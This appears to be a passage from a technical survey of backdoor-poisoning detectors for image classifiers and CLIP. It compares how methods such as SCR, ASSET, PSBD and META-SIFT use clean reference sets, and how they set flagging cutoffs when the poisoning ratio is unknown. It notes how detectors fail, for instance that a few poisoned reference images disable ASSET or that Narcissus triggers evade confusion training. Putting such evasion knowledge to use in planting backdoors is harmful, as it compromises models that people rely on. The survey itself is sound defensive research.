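A clean reference set shows how unpoisoned examples look or behave, so a detector that has one needs to assume less about the poison. Detectors use the clean examples to compute a score, to change how a model trains, or to set the score threshold for flagging an example, and many do more than one of these. They all rely on the set being clean, and a few poisoned images in it can weaken detection surprisingly badly.

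### Clean images inside the score

STRIP, from 2019, lays clean images over the suspect one. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, summarise it, the method blends a suspect image with a small set of clean images and measures the entropy of the model's predictions. If $x_j$ is the suspect image blended with the $j$-th of $n$ clean ones, and $p_c(x_j)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, the average entropy is

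$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{c} p_c(x_j)\log p_c(x_j)$$

When a clean image of a bird is blended with a ship and then with a dog, the model spreads its probability over several classes, so the entropy is high. If an image of a truck is stamped with the trigger square, the square may survive the blending, and the model still confidently classifies the image as a bird. Low entropy is therefore suspicious. Blending is more likely to hide a trigger spread faintly over the whole image.

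STRIP uses clean images only to obscure the content of the input being tested, so contamination among them shouldn't affect the score much. If one of 100 overlaid images carried the trigger, it would make the model confident on one blend in 100, which would barely change the average.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, make heavier use of the clean set. Their detector takes each image labelled "bird" and tries to rebuild its representation from those of clean birds. Let $h_i$ be the representation of the suspect image and $h_j^r$ that of the $j$-th clean image with the same label. SCR looks for the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that minimise

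$$\left\| h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

where $\lambda$ discourages it from leaning on a single clean image. Whatever the mixture can't reproduce is the residual. A mixture of clean birds can imitate wings and sky, but it has no square to offer, so the square's contribution stays in the residual of a stamped truck.

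An unusual but clean bird image also leaves a large residual. SCR therefore looks for a direction that many residuals in a class share, and scores each image by how far its residual points in that direction. When Yang and colleagues used the size of the residual instead, the average TPR over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70.2%. Replacing the tailored mixture with the plain average of the clean images in the class also cut the TPR, to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

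Yang and colleagues varied the number of clean images per class from 3 to 50. Detection was worse with only a few images, because they don't cover the variety within a class and because SCR also uses the clean images to set its cutoff. The true positive rate mostly levelled off at around 30 images per class, while larger sets kept lowering the false positive rate.

Thirty clean images per class comes to 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Both training sets have 50,000 images, so the CIFAR-100 reference set is 6% as large as its training set. In one CIFAR-100 test, the attacker had poisoned only 50 images, so the defender had 60 certified clean images for every poisoned one.

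### Clean images as a lever on training

STRIP and SCR both examine a model that the defender has trained in the usual way. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) objects that this lets the attacker decide how visible the poison will be. The defender controls the training, and the resulting model doesn't need to be accurate as long as it treats poisoned and clean examples differently.

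Their method, confusion training, starts from a model trained on the suspect data and then continues training on two batches at a time. One batch comes from the suspect dataset with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the clean set, with random wrong labels. If $\ell_s$ is the loss on the suspect batch and $\ell_r$ the loss on the mislabelled clean batch, the model minimises

$$\frac{\ell_s + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_r}{\lambda}$$

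with $\lambda$ (a different quantity from SCR's) large enough that the mislabelled batch dominates. Whatever the model learns about wings and beaks from the suspect data, the clean batch keeps contradicting it. Nothing contradicts the square, because no clean image contains one. At the end, the method flags an example if the model still predicts its given label.

The method draws new wrong labels at every step because a large network would otherwise memorise them along with everything else. After each round, it drops the examples with the highest loss, so poison makes up a growing share of what remains.

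Qi and colleagues put the clean set at 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. The images need no labels, because the ordinary backdoored model is accurate enough to supply them. (Pan and colleagues describe the method as needing at least 2,000 labelled images, which doesn't match this account.)

Confusion training depends on the trigger being separate from the ordinary features of the target class. The Narcissus trigger resembles those features, so the mislabelled batch disrupts the trigger as well. Pan and colleagues found that confusion training caught none of the Narcissus images.

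ASSET, their own detector, trains a model towards opposite goals on the two datasets. With $D_b$ for the clean set and $D$ for the suspect dataset, it seeks

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} L\big(f(x|\theta)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} L\big(f(x|\theta)\big)$$

For unlabelled data, $L$ is the variance of the model's raw outputs across the classes, so a low value means the outputs are nearly equal. For labelled data, ASSET uses the ordinary prediction loss in the second term. The training alternates between a step that lowers $L$ on clean images and a step that raises it on suspect ones. The two steps roughly cancel for the clean images in the suspect dataset, because these resemble the clean set. They don't cancel for the poisoned images, which end up with a high loss. ASSET uses this loss as the score.

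This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because clean images dominate the upward step. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop. Using the backdoored model's representations, a small network learns to tell suspect batches from clean ones and passes only the most suspicious images to the upward step. Against BadNets at a poisoning ratio of 5%, the TPR was 39.0% without the inner loop and 99.5% with it.

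ASSET needs very few clean images. In the same BadNets test, it caught 98.2% of the poisoned images with ten clean ones and 99.5% with 1,000. The type of clean image matters more than the number. When Pan and colleagues used ASSET to search CIFAR-10 with clean images from CIFAR-100, it caught 98.6% of the poisoned images. With STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, it caught 87.3%. With traffic signs, it flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

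ABL also intervenes in training, but it has no clean data, so it must assume that the model learns poisoned data faster than clean data. ASSET and confusion training use a clean set, so they need only the weaker assumption that the trigger is absent from that set and differs from what the clean images contain.

### Clean images as a yardstick

Li and colleagues compute their score without any clean images but need them to make it usable. Their detector, PSBD, relies on dropout, which switches off neurons at random. Dropout is normally a training technique, but PSBD applies it when the trained model makes predictions. If $c$ is the class that the full model predicts, $P_c(x)$ its confidence in that class, and $P_c^{(i)}(x)$ its confidence on the $i$-th of $k$ runs with dropout, PSBD computes

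$$\mathrm{PSU}(x) = P_c(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

An image is suspicious if applying dropout only slightly lowers the model's confidence in the class it first predicted. In CIFAR-10 models backdoored with BadNets or WaNet, Li and colleagues found a dropout rate at which the prediction changed for about 80% of clean images, nearly always to the target class, but for almost none of the poisoned images.

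PSBD uses a clean set to choose its dropout rate, because clean and poisoned images are hard to tell apart at the wrong rate and a defender can't tune it on poisoned images. It looks for a rate at which the predicted class changes for roughly 80% of the clean set and the gap between the clean set and the whole suspect dataset is widest. It then sets its cutoff from the clean images' scores. The clean set is unlabelled and equal in size to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

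The gap is a weak signal when poison is rare. If 80% of clean images and none of the poisoned ones change class, the gap between the clean set and the full training set is 8 percentage points at a poisoning ratio of 10%. At 1% it is 0.8 points, about the sampling error for a share measured on 2,500 images. PSBD still found nearly all of the Adaptive-Blend images at a 1% ratio, so the 80% target may matter more than the gap.

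SCR also sets its cutoff using its clean images, and it rebuilds each of them from the others in its class. If a clean image could help rebuild itself, its residual would be close to zero and the cutoff would be far too low.

Even with that precaution, comparing suspect images with clean references can produce many false positives. SCR normally looks for a suspicious class first and examines individual images only in that class. When Yang and colleagues removed the class search, the average FPR on CIFAR-10 rose from 2% to 47%. They attribute the rise to SCR fitting its direction to the suspect images. In a clean class, the direction picks up accidental patterns in the images it was fitted to, so those images score higher along it than clean references not used in the fitting.

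### One poisoned image in a hundred

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested five defences with a clean reference set, then again after replacing a few of its images with poisoned ones. The attack was BadNets for every defence except MW-Net, for which 20% of the training labels were randomly wrong.

| Defence | What it does | Bad images in the set | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
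|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Finds poisoned examples | 1 of 100 | Poisoned examples caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Judges whole models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC over models | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | Repairs a model | 30 of 1,000 | ASR after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Repairs a model | 8 of 1,000 | ASR after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | Trains a model despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

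Only the frequency detector finds individual poisoned examples, by looking for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency spectrum. MNTD takes a trained model and estimates whether it has a backdoor, so its AUROC measures how well it ranks backdoored models above clean ones. An AUROC of 50% is chance.

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a model by reconstructing a likely trigger, adding it to some of the clean images, and retraining the model to ignore it. Without repair, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.4%. Zeng and colleagues argue that I-BAU is more sensitive to contamination because it adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so a handful of poisoned images can counteract the retraining.

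The direction of these results is convincing, but the exact figures are less reliable. The table covers only one level of contamination for each defence, so it can't show the level at which detection starts to get worse. The frequency detector's results also vary a lot within the paper. In a later experiment, Zeng and colleagues drew its 100 reference images at random from data with 5% poison, so about five should have been poisoned. The detector still caught 44.9% of the BadNets images, compared with 3.11% in the earlier test with a single poisoned reference image. With a clean reference set, it caught 89.3% in the later experiment, compared with 99.95% earlier.

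Pan and colleagues ran a more informative test on ASSET, again with BadNets. With no poison among 1,000 reference images, ASSET detected 99.5% of the poisoned examples. That rate fell to 85.4% with one poisoned reference image, 78.7% with five, and 0.16% with ten.

Such a collapse is plausible given how ASSET works. If the clean set contains poisoned images, the step that lowers the loss on that set also lowers it on the trigger, which cancels the effect ASSET relies on. SCR may have a similar weakness, because a stamped truck among the bird references would give the mixture the square it otherwise lacks.

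### Taking the reference set from the suspect data

A defender with no trusted source might draw reference images at random from the suspect dataset. In the bird example, with a poisoning ratio of 1%, 1,000 random images contain ten poisoned ones on average, the number that disabled ASSET. The chance that all 1,000 are clean is about one in 23,000. A random sample of ten images, which was enough for ASSET in the BadNets test, is entirely clean about 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, at least a tenth of the sample is poisoned, and the defender can't tell when this has happened.

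Checking the images by eye is the obvious remedy. Zeng and colleagues prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each set. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned each to one set, so three people checked every set. The inspectors judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

The inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both the labels and the pixels, but more than 86% when it was a clean-label attack, which Zeng and colleagues call feature-only. They rejected 9.1% of the clean images, so on clean-label attacks they were only slightly more likely to reject a poisoned image than a clean one.

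If a defender keeps only the images such inspectors approve, the poisoned share falls from 10% to about 9.5% with a clean-label attack. With a dirty-label attack it falls to about 1.3%, which is still more than ASSET could tolerate. If only 1% of the images were poisoned at the start, a dirty-label attack would leave about 0.1%. Inspectors might do better with larger photographs than with CIFAR-10's tiny ones, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question open.

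Their own answer, META-SIFT, searches for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. If $B$ is the training part, the goal is

$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \notin B} L\big(\theta^*(B), z\big), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

where $B$ takes the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the data overall. A model trained only on clean images has never seen a truck called "bird", so its loss on the stamped trucks is high. If stamped trucks get into $B$, the model learns the square and the loss on the remaining ones falls. The best split should therefore put the poison outside $B$.

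Trying every split is impossible, so META-SIFT gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small network learns to turn an example's current loss into its weight, while the main model trains on the weighted data. This takes only two passes through the dataset. META-SIFT repeats the process with several models, using randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image, and averages the weights. The examples with the highest average weight in each class form the reference set.

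META-SIFT picked 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, none of them poisoned, in every run of each of twelve attacks. It also picked only clean images at poison ratios up to 40%, but failed at 50%, where clean examples are no longer the majority. Zeng and colleagues estimate that it can reliably pick about 5% of a dataset. When they gave the frequency detector the selected images as its reference set, it caught 88.5% of the BadNets images, almost as many as with a pure set.

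The argument behind the split is weakest for Narcissus. Its images have correct labels and a trigger that points towards the target class, so a model trained on clean data should, if anything, find them easy. META-SIFT still avoided them on CIFAR-10. But on traffic signs it did worse against attacks that don't change labels, and against Narcissus its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images.

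Zeng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and adds noise to poisoned images so that META-SIFT would select them as clean. After retraining on the altered data, META-SIFT again picked 1,000 clean images. This is a real success against BadNets, which still worked about 90% of the time, but it means little for Narcissus because the noise had cut that attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%.

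A sifted set may also suit some uses better than others. META-SIFT selects images that a model fits easily, even after cropping and blurring, so the set probably contains few odd or difficult ones. This did no harm in model repair, where Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to 16.4% with sifted images and 18.8% with random clean ones. But a cutoff based on unusually easy images could be too strict and flag many ordinary ones.

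### Why finding some clean images is easier

To compare selections across attacks, Zeng and colleagues use the normalised corruption ratio (NCR). The corruption ratio (CR) is the poisoned share of the selected images, and

$$\mathrm{NCR} = \frac{\mathrm{CR}}{\mathrm{CR}_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%$$

where the denominator is the poisoned share that a random selection would have. In the bird example, a selection of 1,000 images with five poisoned ones has a CR of 0.5% and an NCR of 50%. An NCR of 100% is no better than chance, and zero is perfect.

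Pal and colleagues noted that clean examples are abundant. The bird dataset has 49,500 clean images, so a sifting method can select the 1,000 that are easiest to recognise as clean and ignore every doubtful case.

A detector has to classify the doubtful cases. Suppose a score ranks 450 of the 500 poisoned images as most suspicious and scatters the other 50 evenly through the dataset. The 1,000 least suspicious images would contain only about one of those 50, for an NCR of around 10%. But a detector using the same score would miss most of the 50, possibly enough to keep the backdoor working.

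A defender also cannot turn a perfect sifter into a detector by flagging every image it does not select. In the bird example, the other 49,000 images include all 500 poisoned ones, so the TPR would be 100%, but the FPR would be 98%.

Even when most of the data is clean, a method based on a wrong assumption about which samples are clean can select poisoned ones. One alternative that Zeng and colleagues tested uses the backdoored model to build a typical image of each class, then picks the images closest to it. Against the Narcissus attack, with 10% of the target class poisoned, all 100 images it picked from that class were poisoned (an NCR of 1,000%), evidently because the model had learned the trigger as the typical feature of the class.

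An NCR of zero is also less impressive when poison is rare. In some tests, META-SIFT picked 100 images from a target class that was only 1% poisoned. A random pick of 100 images from that class would be completely clean 37% of the time, but essentially never if a third of the class were poisoned.

### When the dataset serves as its own reference

Some detectors avoid needing a trusted set by treating the suspect data as if it were clean. META-SIFT does this mildly, by assuming that most examples are clean. The method in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) depends on poison being much rarer.

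CLIP is a type of model that learns to match images with captions from the web. An attacker can plant a backdoor in it by poisoning 0.01% of the training data, far less than most attacks on ordinary classifiers need. CLIP's data has no class labels, so detectors that examine one label at a time don't directly apply.

Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have unusually sparse surroundings in CLIP's representation space. Their simplest density-based score compares each image's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. The score is

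$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A value near 1 means $q$ is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a higher value means it is more isolated. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data around that neighbour seems to fill.

The neighbours come from random batches of the suspect dataset, which act as a hidden reference set. At 0.01% poison, a batch of 1,000 images contains no poison about 90% of the time, so a poisoned image is usually compared only with clean ones and looks isolated. Huang and colleagues searched a dataset of about three million captioned images in 15 minutes on four graphics processors, and found an unintentional backdoor in it.

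In their threat model the defender doesn't know the poisoning ratio, but the score still depends on it. At a ratio of 1%, a batch of 1,000 images contains about ten poisoned ones. If their shared trigger draws them together, then with $k = 10$ a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are mostly other poisoned images, and it no longer looks isolated. FLARE, by contrast, looks for a tight cluster of poisoned examples. A defender who doesn't know the ratio can't tell whether to look for isolated images or for a cluster.

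## Setting a cutoff when the poisoning ratio is unknown

Most scores only rank the training examples, so the defender still has to decide how many to remove. If the 500 poisoned images in the bird example had the 500 highest scores, removing the top 500 would remove exactly the poisoned images, but the defender doesn't know that number. Every cutoff rule uses a substitute for it, and a poor substitute can ruin the results even when the score ranks the examples well.

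### Removing 1.5 times a guess

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ask the defender for an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, then remove 1.5 times that many. Suppose the bound covers a whole dataset of $N$ examples. If the defender guesses a poisoning ratio of $g$ and the true ratio is $\pi$, the rule flags $1.5gN$ examples, and even a perfect score can do no better than

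$$\text{TPR} \leq \min\left(1, \frac{1.5g}{\pi}\right), \qquad \text{precision} \leq \min\left(1, \frac{\pi}{1.5g}\right)$$

In the bird dataset, guessing a poisoning ratio of 5% removes 3,750 images. At most 500 of those are poisoned, so precision can't exceed about 13%. Guessing 0.5% removes only 375 images, which leaves at least 125 poisoned images in the dataset. To remove all the poisoned images with a precision of at least 50%, the defender has to guess between 0.67% and 1.33%, which few defenders could do without already knowing the ratio.

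The published algorithm discards more clean images than this because the target class is unknown. It removes 1.5 times the bound from every class. With ten classes and a correct bound of 500, it removes 7,500 images (15% of the dataset), at least 7,000 of them clean. Qi and colleagues lost the same share when they ran the method on unpoisoned data. With a cautious bound of 2,500, it would remove 37,500 images, or three quarters of the dataset.

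*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) keeps the factor of 1.5 but first tries to identify the target class, then removes images only from that class. The ratio is relative to the clean images in that class, so the bird example counts as 10% and the rule removes 750 images. This spares 6,750 clean images if the method picks the right class, but leaves all the poisoned images in the dataset if it picks the wrong one.

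A bad guess of the poisoning ratio can do more damage in SPECTRE than in spectral signatures, because SPECTRE also uses the ratio to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples. An error can therefore distort the scores as well as the cutoff. Hayase and colleagues report that performance isn't sensitive to the factor of 1.5, but this doesn't show that it is insensitive to the ratio itself.

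The theory behind spectral signatures doesn't specifically support a factor of 1.5 either. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of a class. Tran and colleagues call the clean and poisoned images separable if there is a threshold score with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images below it. Almost as many clean images as poisoned ones could therefore score above the threshold. If those clean images ranked highest, removing the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as were poisoned, would catch only about half the poisoned ones. Guaranteeing the removal of all poisoned images above the threshold would require a factor of nearly 2.

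### One detector, three quotas

Researchers who test these methods usually know the true number of poisoned images and give it to the detector, which makes the test an oracle setting. They don't all use the number in the same way. The number of images that a detector flagged follows from its published error rates, because it equals TPR times the number of poisoned images plus FPR times the number of clean ones. Three tests of SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images, give very different totals:

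| Test | Attack | TPR | FPR | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Adaptive-Blend | 83.4% | 0.17% | about 500 |
| Pan and colleagues | Label-consistent | 99.8% | 0.51% | about 750 |
| Li and colleagues | Adaptive-Blend | 75.3% | 14.4% | about 7,500 |

The quota fixes the size of each list, whatever the attack. Yang and colleagues say they gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, and their rates match a list of exactly that length. Pan and colleagues' rates match a list 1.5 times as long as the true number of poisoned images. Li and colleagues' rates match a list with 1.5 times the true number from each of ten classes. This is the rule for spectral signatures, but Hayase and colleagues published a different one for SPECTRE.

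In Li and colleagues' tests with 5,000 poisoned images, a quota of 1.5 times the true number would be larger than a whole class. The rates for those tests imply that SPECTRE flagged about 25,000 images, half the dataset, so the code presumably had a cap. Most of SPECTRE's 40.6% average FPR in that paper comes from the quota rather than from a weakness in the score.

Knowing the exact number of poisoned images doesn't help when the ranking is wrong. Yang and colleagues planted 1,000 BadNets images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 clean images per class. SPECTRE was given the target class and flagged 1,000 images, 508 of which were poisoned. Because the class had only 500 clean images, any 1,000 images flagged from it would include at least 500 poisoned ones. SPECTRE had ranked almost every clean image above the cutoff, so its TPR of 50.8% was close to the worst possible.

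### Rules that don't use the ratio

Several detectors set their cutoff without a value for the poisoning ratio. The table gives their average false positive rates over the attacks in each test. A dash means this comparison has no figure.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSPC, from Pal and colleagues | 12.7% | – | 0.6% |
| Activation clustering, tested by Pan and colleagues | 32.0% | – | – |
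| ASSET, from Pan and colleagues | 1.5% | – | – |
| PSBD, from Li and colleagues | 13.6% | – | 12.1% |
| PSBD, rerun by Yang and colleagues | 19.9% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| SCR, from Yang and colleagues | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| SCR without class screening | 47.1% | 56.2% | 63.0% |

An automatic cutoff saves the defender from guessing the poisoning ratio, but it can still flag too many clean images. At a false positive rate of 13.6%, a detector would flag about 6,700 clean images in the bird dataset to find at most 500 poisoned ones.

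### A cutoff at zero

MSPC's cutoff of zero amounts to a majority vote over the brightened versions of an image. Pal and colleagues use an odd number of multipliers so that the vote can't tie. The user doesn't have to set anything, but the cutoff still depends on choices Pal and colleagues made, such as how much to brighten the images and how much weight to give a changed prediction.

The majority vote alone doesn't explain MSPC's performance. Pal and colleagues also tested the older SPC score with a cutoff of 0.5, which is the same vote without the mask. On CIFAR-10, SPC detected 56.9% of the BadNets images and 12.7% of the blended ones, and flagged about 18% of the clean images in both tests. MSPC detected nearly all the poisoned images in both.

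MSPC's FPR varied from 10.2% to 15.6% across the attacks on CIFAR-10. With the same cutoff, it stayed between 0.3% and 0.6% on Tiny ImageNet and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The number of classes may explain most of this difference. The mask hides most of a clean image, and the model might assign nearly all such images to one class. Clean images already in that class would keep their prediction, so MSPC would flag them. That class would make up about 10% of the data on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 0.5% on the other two datasets, which have 200 each.

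The accuracy of retrained models fits this explanation. When Pal and colleagues removed the flagged images from CIFAR-10 and retrained, test accuracy fell by six to nine percentage points. Losing one of the ten classes entirely would lower it by about nine. On the two datasets with 200 classes, accuracy barely changed. Counting the false positives by class would show whether the explanation is correct.

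### Splitting the data in two

Another way to avoid guessing the poisoning ratio is to let an algorithm divide the examples into two groups and flag one of them. Activation clustering splits every class this way and flags the smaller group, which can be nearly half of a clean class. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it flagged between 40% and 45% of the clean images under each of the four dirty-label attacks.

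FLARE divides the whole dataset once and flags the more stable cluster, so it can succeed or fail completely. Yang and colleagues ran it with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, half the lowest ratio in Hou and colleagues' own tests. It found 97.8% of the blended images and flagged almost no clean ones, but found only 7% of the BadNets images. In a test with 5% of the data poisoned by the SSBA attack, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, FLARE flagged half of the clean images and less than 1% of the poisoned ones.

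When FLARE missed the poison, its FPR was often between 9% and 10% on CIFAR-10, about 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. These rates roughly match the share of a single class in datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes, so FLARE had probably mistaken one whole clean class for the poison. Even an FPR of 0.5% can therefore mean that the cleaned dataset has no examples left of some class.

ASSET scores each image by a loss that its training pushes up on poisoned images. Splitting these scores by fitting two Gaussian curves, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, goes wrong when poison is rare, as Pan and colleagues explain. Clean losses often have more than one peak, and the few poisoned images have almost no influence on the fit, so the two curves describe the data best when both cover clean images.

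Pan and colleagues discard the half of the dataset with the highest losses and fit one Gaussian to the losses of the rest. They then flag any image in the full dataset whose loss is so high that the fitted density falls below $10^{-6}$. If no more than half the data is poisoned and the poisoned images have the highest losses, the discarded half contains all of them, so the Gaussian is fitted only to clean images.

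This cutoff adapts well to the amount of poison. When Pan and colleagues varied the number of BadNets images from 25 to 25,000, ASSET missed none of the 25 and only four of the 25,000. If the poisoning ratio were above 50%, some poison would remain in the half used for the fit.

The cutoff is less strict than it seems, though. Pan and colleagues say that it keeps more than 99.99% of what the fitted Gaussian would generate. If the fitted curve has a standard deviation of 1, a density of $10^{-6}$ lies about five standard deviations above its mean. But when poison is rare, the discarded half is almost entirely clean, so the remaining images have a lower average loss and a smaller spread than clean images in general. If clean losses followed a Gaussian, a cutoff five of the lower half's standard deviations above that half's mean would be only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean for all clean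 images, and about 1.3% of clean images would exceed it.

ASSET's actual FPR was below 0.8% for six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, so this does little harm in practice. Against WaNet, which poisoned 10% of the data, the FPR was 8.1%.

The best cutoff for a score depends on what the defender will do with the flagged images. The same detector uses a different cutoff inside its training loop, where it picks suspicious images for the step that raises the loss. Pan and colleagues want that batch to be mostly poison and accept that it misses some. At the end, they want to find as much poison as possible.

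### Taking the cutoff from clean images

A clean reference set allows a more direct method. The defender scores the clean images, decides what share of clean data to lose, and sets the cutoff at the matching percentile. This works at any poisoning ratio because the ratio doesn't affect clean images' scores.

PSBD sets its cutoff at the 25th percentile of its clean reference images' scores, where a low score is suspicious. Li and colleagues describe this as roughly the tolerable loss of clean training data. A quarter is a lot to lose, but the average FPR in their own tests was lower, at 13.6% on CIFAR-10 and 19.2% on a set of German traffic signs. The model has already trained on the suspect images, so it is probably more confident in them than in the reference images. Its confidence in them can then fall further under dropout, which makes them look less suspicious.

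This gap between training images and reference images helps PSBD, but it means the percentile doesn't control the FPR. In their rerun, Yang and colleagues gave every detector 30 clean images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues had used 2,500. PSBD's FPR on CIFAR-10 rose to 19.9%, although differences in the attacks and training may also have contributed. The same rule flagged only 2.5% of clean images on CIFAR-100.

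SCR allows for the size of its reference set. For each class that it examines, it takes the scores of the $m$ clean reference images, with mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and sets the cutoff at

$$\tau = \bar{s} + t_{0.99,\,m-1}\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}}$$

where $t_{0.99,\,m-1}$ is the 99th percentile of Student's $t$ distribution, a bell curve with wider tails for small samples. If a class's clean scores followed a Gaussian, a new clean image would exceed the cutoff 1% of the time. With 30 reference images, the cutoff is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With three, it is eight, so SCR would miss a lot of poison.

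Before that, SCR decides which classes to examine. It measures the strength $U_c$ of the shift that residuals in class $c$ have in common and compares it with the other classes:

$$Z_c = \frac{U_c - \mathrm{median}(U)}{\mathrm{MAD}(U)}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a class from the median. SCR examines individual images only in classes with $Z_c$ above 10 and keeps every image in the others.

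Most of SCR's low FPR comes from this screening. On CIFAR-10, an FPR of 2% is a little under 1,000 clean images. If they all come from the target class, SCR flags almost a fifth of the clean images in that class. The same calculation gives more than 40% for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These figures are far above the nominal 1% and much closer to the 47% to 63% that SCR flags when it examines every class. The cutoff is poor in any class because SCR fits its direction to the suspect images, and the screening limits the resulting false positives to one class.

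Screening by class also means that missing a poisoned class leaves all of its poisoned images in the data. SCAn, the detector from Tang and colleagues, tests whether each class looks like one group of images or two. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it flagged almost no clean images but failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. SCR identified the poisoned class every time, though all the attacks had a single target class.

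### Estimating the ratio from the scores

A defender who could estimate the poisoning ratio from the scores themselves would have a better basis for a quota. Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. If $f_0$ is the distribution of scores among clean examples and $f_1$ the distribution among poisoned ones, the scores of the whole dataset follow

$$f(s) = (1-\pi)\,f_0(s) + \pi f_1(s)$$

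The defender sees only $f$, which is compatible with many values of $\pi$ without further assumptions. Suppose 5% of the images have scores well above the rest. They could all be poisoned, or they could all be clean photographs of dark objects, which MSPC's predecessor tended to score highly. The scores are identical in both cases, but the poisoning ratio is 5% in the first and zero in the second. With more data, the defender could estimate $f$ more precisely but still couldn't distinguish the two cases.

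Clean reference images narrow the range, because they give an estimate of $f_0$. The clean part of the mixture can't exceed the whole at any score, so $(1-\pi)f_0(s) \leq f(s)$ everywhere, and therefore

$$\pi \geq 1 - \inf_s \frac{f(s)}{f_0(s)}$$

where the infimum is the smallest value that the ratio approaches at any score. This is only a lower bound. It equals the true ratio if there is some range of scores where clean examples occur and poisoned ones practically never do, an assumption known as irreducibility.

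Backdoor data can easily violate it. Suppose that 450 of the 500 poisoned images in the bird dataset have high scores and the other 50 score like clean images. The dataset's scores are then an exact mixture of 99.1% clean-looking scores and 0.9% high ones. Even a perfect estimator would return 0.9%, because the scores don't distinguish those 50 images from the clean ones. That is a sensible quota for this score, since going further down the list would mostly remove clean images. But a defender who took it for the true ratio would think the dataset was clean after removing 450 images.

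Sampling error also limits how small a poisoning ratio the defender can detect. Suppose the defender sets the cutoff at the 99th percentile of 2,500 clean images and, if more than 1% of the suspect data falls above it, treats the excess as poison. The true share of clean images above that cutoff is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points. The defender could still notice a poisoning ratio of 1%, but not the 0.05% that Narcissus needs.

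Estimating the poisoning ratio by subtracting the expected false positives also requires reference images that score like the clean training images. They didn't in Li and colleagues' BadNets test, where 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. PSBD flagged all of the poison and 10.4% of the clean images, or 19.4% of the dataset. Its 25th-percentile cutoff should have flagged 25% even without any poison, so the subtraction would give a negative poisoning ratio.

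Without reference images, the defender has to assume something about the shape of $f_0$, as ASSET does with its Gaussian. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023) take a broader approach in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. The contamination factor is the share of anomalies in a dataset, and most anomaly detectors need it to set their cutoff. The method runs several detectors on the unlabelled data, fits a mixture model to their combined scores and returns a probability distribution for the contamination factor. On 22 datasets, these distributions were well calibrated, and cutoffs based on their means worked better than several alternatives.

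A distribution is more useful to a defender than a single guess because it shows how far off the quota could be. But the method relies on ordinary detectors being able to pick out the anomalies. They may miss poisoned examples, since a trigger can behave like any other feature of the data and an attacker can design the poison to blend in. The estimate could then reflect the share of unusual but clean photographs. A defender would also need a much more precise estimate than many anomaly detection tasks require, because an error of half a percentage point is 250 images in CIFAR-10.

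### A dataset with no poison

An evaluator can test any cutoff rule without planting a backdoor by running the detector on the original dataset, where every flagged image is a false positive. The test also covers a situation that a defender may well face, since many suspect datasets contain no poison.

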